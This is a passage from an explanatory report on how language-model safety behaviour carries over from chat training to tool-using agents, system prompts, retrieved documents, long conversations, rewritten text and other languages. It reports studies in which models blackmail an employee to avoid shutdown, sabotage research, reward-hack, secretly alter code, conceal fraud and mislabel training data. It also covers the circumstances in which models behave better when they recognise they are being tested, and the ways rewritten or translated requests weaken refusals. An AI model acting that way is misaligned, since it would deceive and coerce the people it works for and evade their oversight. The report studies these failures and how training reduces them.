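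A loss rate measures how often the mismatched model's answers lose to the oracle's, not how much its accuracy drops. The model could lose 88% of comparisons while giving acceptable answers to every prompt, if the oracle's were usually a little better. On the time axis, it lost about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is not far from even. The study's average loss rate of 73% therefore doesn't mean that models became 73% worse or that a deployer would notice a problem.

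The experiment also differs from a commercial developer's situation. Seegmiller and Preum compared parts of WildChat with one another, not with a developer's alignment data, and trained each model on only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts from a narrow source. They didn't test whether a broad mixture would have closed the gap. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one, but that range is too small to show much about today's largest models. Most importantly, the judge assessed helpfulness, and the researchers started with data that excluded toxic conversations. The experiment is good evidence that users' prompts vary a lot and that training on matching prompts helps, but it didn't measure whether models still refuse harmful requests under the same shifts.

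### What applications add

WildChat consists of what people typed into a chat window, but in an application, much of the input comes from the deployer's program. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, studied 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, including projects by Uber and Microsoft. A template is a fixed text with slots that the program fills in for each request. Of these templates, 50.9% had a slot for material to work on, such as a document or a piece of code, 19.5% had one for background such as the chat history, and only 24.5% had one for a user's question.

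The fixed text also differs from casual chat. About 28% of templates assign the model a role, 36% set constraints and 40% specify an output format, most often JSON, which other programs can read. Nearly half of the constraints specify what to leave out. Mao and colleagues tested one such constraint, an instruction to output only the JSON, on 15 filled-in templates. It raised the share of outputs with no extra text from 40% to 100% for a Llama 3 model and from 87% to 100% for GPT-4o. An ordinary refusal in prose would break that instruction, so a model that receives a harmful request through such a template cannot both follow the required format and refuse in the way it probably learned in alignment.

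These percentages are approximate, since language models did most of the labelling and human checkers found it 81–86% accurate. The templates also date from January 2024 or earlier. Still, they differ greatly from the alignment data. Half of the templates insert a document or similar material, while only about 19% of InstructGPT's customer prompts were of a kind that normally includes one. In the hotel chain's booking assistant, the model might receive a page of rules, a rate list and a reservation record before the guest's question about the lost key.

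Agents, which use tools over many steps, receive even less of their input from people. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June report on how people use Claude that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" that use. When the output was a blog post or article, the median conversation in its chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds, but the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, had a single human prompt. After that prompt, the model probably reads mostly files, tool results and its own earlier output, which a developer would miss by collecting only the human's messages.

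Applications also have narrower groups of users than a general chatbot. In 2025, Anthropic found that businesses using Claude through its API did more coding and office work than people using the chat product, and less education and writing. In 77% of the business uses, people handed over a task and had little further involvement, compared with about 50% in chat. A single application is usually narrower still. The hotel's assistant would get thousands of messages about check-in times and almost none about poetry, and the few dangerous requests would be phrased in terms of bookings and room keys.

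The mix of inputs also changes after release. The Decoder reported, from Anthropic's data, that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's chat site in the three months to February 2026. Some changes recur weekly or yearly. Anthropic's June report found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. It also found that requests about US taxes were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A deployer who sampled a week of traffic in May would have seriously underestimated how often users ask for tax advice.

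## Does alignment taught in chat carry over to agents that use tools?

An agent reads different inputs than a chatbot does, and it can do harm by acting as well as by writing. If a developer's alignment data is nearly all chat, the model has to apply what it learned about replying to people when it chooses actions. The most direct way to test whether it does so is to make the same request in a chat and to an agent with tools.

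In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 384 harmful requests they had written about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model received every request once as a plain chat message and once with tools available, such as one that changes a student's grade. The models refused 44–76% of the chat versions. When given tools, they made unsafe tool calls for 10–52% of the requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. Part of this gap may come from wording, because the tool versions also told the model which tools to use.

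In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tried to get six frontier models to misuse tools, and their results show that a raw safety score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

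Sometimes a model refused in its text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases even when the system prompt instructed the model to check that each action was authorised. They scored the text only after the tool calls had finished, so in some cases the model may have read the records and then declined to pass them on. That is still a breach, because the tool descriptions labelled the data as sensitive, but it is less serious than disclosing the records.

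Gupta and colleagues also compared each model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless chat prompts, and used the difference as a rough refusal signal. In four of the five models this signal was weaker when tools were present, and in all five unsafe calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped calling tools at all. The weaker signal therefore explains some of the gap, but less than half of it in most of the models.

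### Why did Claude 4 models resort to blackmail?

The best-documented case of this problem in a commercial model comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment. In one test, a model handling email at a fictional company learns that an employee is about to wipe it and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of its later investigation.

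*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account and considers three explanations. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other skills, such as coding, might have generalised badly. Or the alignment training might have had gaps, so that in situations it didn't cover, the model reverted to its pretraining prior, continuing the text as it would have after pretraining alone.

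Anthropic concluded that gaps in its alignment training were largely responsible for the misaligned actions its models took when using tools. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat with no tool use. Such data had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Adding more of it didn't seem to help much. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned actions fell only slightly and levelled off early.

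On this account, the model responds to the blackmail prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story about a threatened AI. Pretraining data contains many such stories, and in many of them the AI behaves badly.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether an AI would sabotage cancer research when given the chance, and varied only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the AI was named Claude, but significantly more often under other names, which the researchers picked at random. Changing the name is close to pure covariate shift, and deployers do it all the time. The hotel chain, for example, would probably give its booking assistant its own name.

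The name effect suggests that good behaviour was partly tied to a character called Claude, but it doesn't show what the model falls back on without that character. To study this, Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's prior. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it the same generic chat training as a comparison model. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else resembling the tests.

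In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide outside evidence from a more tightly controlled experiment. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short written scenarios.

| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
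| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Part of the difference survived later chat training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. But after chat training, the model given extra documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one given ordinary text, which fits this pattern less well. A pretraining prior exists and can outlast alignment training, but the test was multiple choice and involved no tools, so it doesn't show how often agents fall back on that prior.

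The case against the other two explanations is uneven. Kutasov and colleagues point out that alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a baseline model without any of their new data. This is good evidence that the alignment rewards weren't encouraging blackmail, but the reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about training for other skills. That training can do damage. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on tool-use transcripts raised a Llama model's information leak rate from 4.6% to about 24%.

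### Near-copies of the test and chats about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic first tried training on situations like the ones in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate scenarios that gave an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then kept only transcripts in which the AI behaved well. They measured the effect on Claude Sonnet 4 with tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

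| Added training data | Tokens | Average rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice chats | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the plain near-copies barely helped, even though every transcript showed an AI passing up an unethical option much like those in the tests. In many transcripts, the AI just did its task and ignored the option. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then deleted the instruction before training. These responses explicitly weighed the ethics of the situation, and training on them cut the rate to 3%.

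About 3 million tokens of advice chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act on more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks on both sides, declines to pick a threshold, and says the people responsible for the grid should decide.

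Training on chats about ethics was not enough by itself. To produce the final dataset, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, training on the advice chats left the rate at 19%, only slightly below the starting rate. Compared with the full process, skipping a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%.

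The advice chats also improved the model's results on an automated audit covering a much wider range of misbehaviour, but training on near-copies of the test did not. This would be expected if near-copies mainly fix the model's behaviour in situations they resemble. Suppose a model acts badly in 22% of all the dilemmas an agent might meet, and 1% of those dilemmas resemble the test. Training that removes every failure in that 1% brings the failure rate on the test to zero but the overall rate only to 21.8%. The developer also loses a useful test, because a good score no longer indicates good behaviour elsewhere. The model might have learned to be careful only when an inbox contains compromising information.

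Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on near-copies of the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell to almost zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had newer kinds of training. The low rate may also have depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

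### Documents, stories and unused tools

If the pretraining prior is part of the problem, a developer can also try to change it by training on more pretraining-style text. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write fictional stories, as well as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution. They trained a base model on this text before a small amount of generic chat training. (Model spec midtraining is a closely related method.) With a large set that emphasised positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% in the table, which is an average over three tests on a finished model.

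Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in ordinary but difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the emphasis on composure mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have had the same effect.

Such a gain would be of little use if later training erased it. To test this, the researchers used reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks to train four versions of a smaller model, three of which had already been trained on the constitution documents. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned than the others throughout.

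Changing the form of the training inputs also helped. Anthropic's existing harmlessness tasks mostly consisted of a harmful request with little or no system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues left the requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. These tasks still weren't agentic, since the model never needed the tools and a human user was always present, but mixing them in made the model improve somewhat faster on the agentic tests. The right response to each request stayed the same, so widening the input distribution this way took little extra work. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

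### When chat training hides a problem

A model can also fall back on things other than its pretraining prior. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to get high scores in training without doing the task properly (reward hacking), for example by tricking the program that checks their code. Learning to do this made the models misbehave in other ways too. The researchers then applied standard safety training with human feedback, using chat-like prompts.

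According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misaligned behaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests. The 70% is the highest figure among several tests, so the typical remainder may have been smaller. Even so, a developer who tested only in chat would have seen no misaligned behaviour.

In this case, chat training failed to override bad behaviour the model had learned in an earlier stage of the developer's own training, whereas with Claude 4 it apparently failed to override bad behaviour learned from fiction. In both cases, chat training corrected the model on inputs like those in its data but left much of its earlier behaviour intact on other inputs.

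Dubiński and colleagues found a much weaker version of the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. Almost all of its answers to ordinary questions were then acceptable. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of code, the misaligned share was about ten times higher, but only 0.41%. So chat training can sometimes remove nearly all of a problem, even on inputs that resemble the data that caused it. However, this experiment involved no tools, and the misbehaviour came from a small amount of supervised fine-tuning, which may be easier to undo than behaviour learned in long reinforcement learning.

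### How much of the gap did chat data close?

The model trained on the advice chats behaved much better when using tools, even though the chats contained no tool use. This is strong evidence that safety learned in chat can carry over to agents. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test.

But the advice chats were closer to the tests than they look. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. They then built the dilemmas around those principles. The chats differed from the tests in form and in who had to act, but they involved much the same temptation. A developer who had never seen a model blackmail anyone might not have thought to write them.

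*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) suggests that this targeting mattered. In the study, models trained on behaviour that was right in one context then misbehaved in others, on matters of gender equality, privacy and physical safety. Adding data aimed at the affected area helped substantially, while adding general alignment data helped little. However, the advice chats also improved results on the broader audit, so their effect wasn't confined to one kind of temptation.

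Some outside evidence supports using a constitution. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) applied one while a model was running, without retraining it, and almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information in simulated agentic tasks. A system prompt reduced these leaks much less. The method also made the model refuse more harmless requests and perform somewhat worse at coding and calling tools.

Newer models still fail in situations their developers didn't anticipate. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues placed 14 models from six developers, including several Claude models trained with the newer methods, in simulated jobs with realistic tools and coworkers. Some models secretly altered code, helped conceal fraud, mislabelled data to influence how other models would be trained, or helped an employee leak confidential information. Some of these failures were common in certain models and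 absent from others. The researchers were searching for failures and refined their scenarios against particular models, and most comparisons used only 20 runs per model. The results therefore show that such failures exist, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

The gap between chat and agents therefore seems to come partly from form and partly from subject matter. On form, Gupta and colleagues found that much the same request could get a refusal in chat and a harmful action with tools. On subject matter, Claude 4's alignment data apparently included few cases in which doing the right thing meant giving up a goal. Anthropic's results suggest that good chat data can do a lot to close the gap in subject matter, and perhaps the gap in form. Running matched requests like those of Gupta and colleagues on a model before and after advice training would show whether learning the reasons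 for good behaviour also makes refusals carry over to tools.

### From one agent to several

Deployers increasingly divide work among several agents, which changes the inputs again. An agent may receive a small piece of a task from another agent and never see the whole. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Refusals were also much less effective in a team. When some agents declined to work on a harmful consulting proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

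Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. The study compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager splitting it among eight coders running on the same model.

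With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that doesn't recommend too much misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer couldn't have predicted either result from how the model behaves alone, or used one result to predict the other.

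Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a harm when they noticed one. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This result may overstate how much these behaviours explain, because the model that labelled them had access to each run's final result, although it had to support every label with a quotation. The link was weaker on the recommender task.

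Each coding agent may have followed its own instructions correctly. Developers train models to stay within their assigned task, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work uninvited could cause other problems. A test that scores one response at a time could therefore pass every agent in a team, even if the program they produce together sends patients with sepsis home.

Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams of every model back to the level of a single agent. On the recommender, it brought them within a few points of that level, except for Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points below. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety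 problems.

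## How much do system prompts, added documents, long conversations and other languages weaken safety behaviour?

Many applications use the developer's model weights unchanged. If the deployer also keeps the developer's standard for acceptable behaviour, any loss of safety must come from the input. Researchers can measure this loss by sending the same request with and without a preceding system prompt, set of documents or long conversation, or by translating it into another language. They have to count harmful compliance (carrying out a harmful request) and excessive refusal (turning down a harmless one) separately, because a change that reduces one often increases the other.

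### System prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

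d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

A high d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones well. A low c means the model refuses readily, whether or not the request is safe.

The study tested 13 models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and 450 requests from XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script. It used eight families of system prompts, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification.

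All 13 models had a lower c with prompts that urged them to refuse (0.302 on average) than with prompts that urged them to answer (0.553). The average d′ varied much less, at 2.46 with the prompts that urged an answer and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to answer only when the evidence supported it. More detailed instructions also lowered c without reliably changing d′. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

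The remaining 18% includes clarifying questions and safe alternatives, which Gupta and Tanwisuth counted as non-refusals, so it isn't a harmful-compliance rate. The automated labels are also rough, since a human rater agreed with them on 69% of 105 responses. The three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only about 30 requests per prompt. Still, the main result, that a stern safety instruction reduces harmful answers but increases needless refusals, is plausible and useful to a deployer.

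*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also reports that prompts stressing safety made excessive refusal worse. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, safety prompts led to only small and inconsistent improvements in refusing harmful requests. With one such prompt, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless requests in one test.

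Some system prompts make a model much safer. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a system prompt that cast the model as a "Safety Monitor" raised its refusal rate for attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. A deployer who builds on the API but judges the model by trying it on claude.ai would therefore overestimate how safe it is without those instructions.

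Models also differ widely in how much the wording of the system prompt affects refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 36 biology research requests with four alternative system prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. A model with a stable refusal rate can still consistently refuse legitimate research.

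### Personas and the Grok episode

Deployers often give their assistants a character. Anthropic tested Claude under other names and found that even a new name can affect its behaviour. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) found that a harmless librarian persona stopped Claude Opus from writing code in a fifth of cases but had almost no effect on GPT-5.5.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned seven models eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, and tested them on XSTest. At the start of a conversation, models with personas complied with more harmful requests than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless requests. Because both errors increased, these personas made the models worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study mostly did not have this effect.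 The difference between models with and without personas was smaller in larger models. Several of the characters are villains, though, and a friendlier persona, such as a cheerful hotel concierge, might have a smaller effect.

The best-known failure in a live product involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Fortune (2025) reported that users were noticing Grok shift to the political right, and that one outside programmer attributed this to the new instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

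xAI took Grok offline and apologised. According to The Decoder, the company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which led the bot to copy the tone of the posts it was answering even when they were extremist, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The apology suggests that xAI's standard had not changed. The bot's inputs had, and its replies were wrong by the company's own rules.

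In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the fault began with a code update late on July 7, after the weekend change to the public instructions. It lasted 16 hours, according to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025). Musk gave a somewhat different explanation, that the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". It is hard to tell from these accounts which sentence in Grok's instructions caused the behaviour, or how much another model would have resisted it. Models differ greatly in how they respond to system prompts, so the model itself was probably part of the cause.

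### Retrieved documents

Many deployers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and inserts them into the prompt. This usually makes answers more accurate, and a deployer might expect it to make them safer too if the collection is clean.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a study from Bloomberg and two universities, tested this with 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models. For each question, a search engine picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the model had to answer from those. An automated judge then decided whether the answer was unsafe. These are some of the results:

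| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the retrieved documents were all safe and 31.5% of the time when the set contained an unsafe one. Only 5.3% of the sets contained an unsafe document, so the model's overall rate was about 9.2%, and about four in five of its unsafe answers came after safe documents. Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. Gemma's low rate was misleading, because it refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test with retrieved documents.

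An and colleagues found two patterns in a sample of the unsafe answers. Sometimes the model put harmless material to harmful use, for example by drawing on an article about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting that denial. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, although it was told to use only the documents. The model without documents received a different instruction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the instruction.

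Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, varied the documents more carefully. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions and first checked how often the models gave the correct answer:

| Model | No documents | Documents contain the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
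| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Correct answers aren't always harmful, so three automated judges rated harm separately from correctness. In every model, harmful answers were most common when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, the rate of harmful answers returned to about its original level or below in three models, but rose slightly in Phi-4 and clearly in Qwen. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the requested information, then supplied it anyway.

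Every model gave the fewest harmful answers with unrelated documents, so prompt length alone can't explain the loss of safety. But this result overstates how safe the models were. They often declined because they couldn't find the answer in documents about gardening or birds, and such refusals would disappear with more relevant documents.

The two studies disagree about how dangerous safe documents are. The choice of models or the definition of "safe" could explain this. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of their safe sets may have contained useful parts of an answer. The studies agree on the larger danger, which is that a model that would otherwise refuse often complies when its input contains the forbidden information. The hotel chain's assistant faces this danger if the program inserts a reservation record that contains the husband's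 room number.

### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. The post didn't say how often this happened.

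Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, which were not selected for length, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5.

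OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a further repair called "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on later, even in a new conversation. Together with new training, these improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% would both be improvements of 50%, but the first would leave 40% of responses unsafe and the second 10%.

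Anthropic has also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1. These figures compare models, so they don't show how much of the remaining failure is due to conversation length.

Long conversations probably create two separate problems. First, the right response to a message can depend on what came much earlier. A question about medicine doses is ordinary on its own but alarming after a long talk about suicide, and OpenAI's summaries address this case. Second, a model might comply late in a conversation with a request it would have refused at the start.

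*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe responses became less common over conversations of up to 101 turns. On one starting prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of safe responses fell from 46% at turn 11 to 28% at the deepest turn, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B's fell as low as 15%. But the conversations were adversarial, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary users, and the experiment doesn't establish that accumulated text alone caused the decline.

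Longer conversations can also improve safety. Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked models the same XSTest questions after conversations of various lengths, up to more than 100 rounds. As the conversations grew, models with personas refused more of the harmful requests, until they behaved much like models without a persona. One possible reason is that the accumulated text dilutes the persona description. After interview-style conversations, the models also refused more harmless questions. For example, Gemma 3, playing one of the personas, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show but refused it after 102 rounds.

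If dilution is the explanation, it might also weaken any safety rules in a deployer's system prompt. Most users would never have conversations that long, though. The longest of these conversations exceeded 99.99% of those in WildChat, the collection of real chats described earlier.

### Rewritten text

In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions that test usefulness and requests that test safety, using the same fixed, reversible rule for both. The rule preserved the meaning, but the resulting text looked like no ordinary language. Models usually can't work with such text straight away, so the researchers first had to teach them the rule.

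The experiments on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet used examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Gemini's harmful-compliance rate rose from 2.3% on ordinary requests to 43.0% on rewritten ones. Its accuracy changed by 7.3 points on a test of general knowledge, 2.0 on school mathematics and not at all on science questions. Claude's harmful-compliance rate rose from 0% to 12%. Claude stayed accurate in science and mathematics but lost more accuracy in general knowledge, apparently because its answers to rewritten multiple-choice questions were more reserved.

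Behaviours other than refusal also worsened. On rewritten text, Gemini sided with a user's preferred answer over the correct one in 68.7% of cases, up from 52.0%, and gave stereotyped answers in 15.7%, up from 2.0%. However, a tenth of the material used to teach the model the rule in these two tests was itself harmful, which may have contributed to the increases.

The study covered eight models, but most of the others learned the rule through fine-tuning, which changes the weights. The comparison between ordinary and rewritten requests is still valid because Li and colleagues gave both to the same fine-tuned copy. GPT-4.1 mini complied with 13.3% of harmful requests in ordinary form and 74.3% in rewritten form, while its accuracy on ordinary and rewritten questions differed by at most 10 points. Before fine-tuning, it scored zero on rewritten questions and complied with no rewritten harmful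 requests, presumably because it couldn't read them. A Llama model that learned the rule from harmless examples alone complied with 1.7% of ordinary harmful requests and 40.3% of rewritten ones.

Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly all its mathematical ability on rewritten text, so it lost its usefulness too. Mistral-7B complied with about 80% of harmful requests in both forms.

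This experiment is better evidence than the reward-model comparisons that safety can generalise less well than competence. Refusal rates and exam scores are on different scales, so the changes aren't strictly comparable. But a model that answers science questions equally well in both forms clearly understands the text, so confusion is unlikely to explain a 40-point rise in harmful compliance. Each test had only 100 items, run three times, and ordinary users don't write like this. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how alignment generalises than about how often ordinary applications fail.

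### Other languages

Translation is a more common change of form, and mostly a milder one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint test that Vij, Chua and colleagues coordinated among safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The test covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and people checked the automated judge's labels.

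On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10–15% of English. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. Results were weakest on attempts to override the model's instructions, where only about half of responses in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model.

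The institutes also found that the automated judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. Other multilingual studies that rely on such a judge may therefore underestimate the harm.

Safety behaviour can be weaker in languages with little text on the internet. *AfriGuard* (2026) found low refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages, and higher rates for the same prompts in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven unmodified open models in such languages, and their average harmful-compliance rates ranged from 1.2% to 37.2%. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, even before multilingual fine-tuning.

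Poor comprehension doesn't seem to fully explain these errors. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones. The researchers could also still tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful. When they strengthened the internal signal that goes with refusal in languages like English, refusals returned in a Qwen model. This resembles the weaker refusal signal in models with access to tools.

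Excessive refusal can also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 legitimate medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused none in English or German, but refused six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### Learned prefixes

Prompt tuning also leaves the model's weights alone. The learned vectors, or prefix, affect the model through attention, the step in which the model computes, for each token, a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. Let h be this average without the prefix, p the average over the prefix vectors alone, and λ the share of the total weight that goes to the prefix. Then

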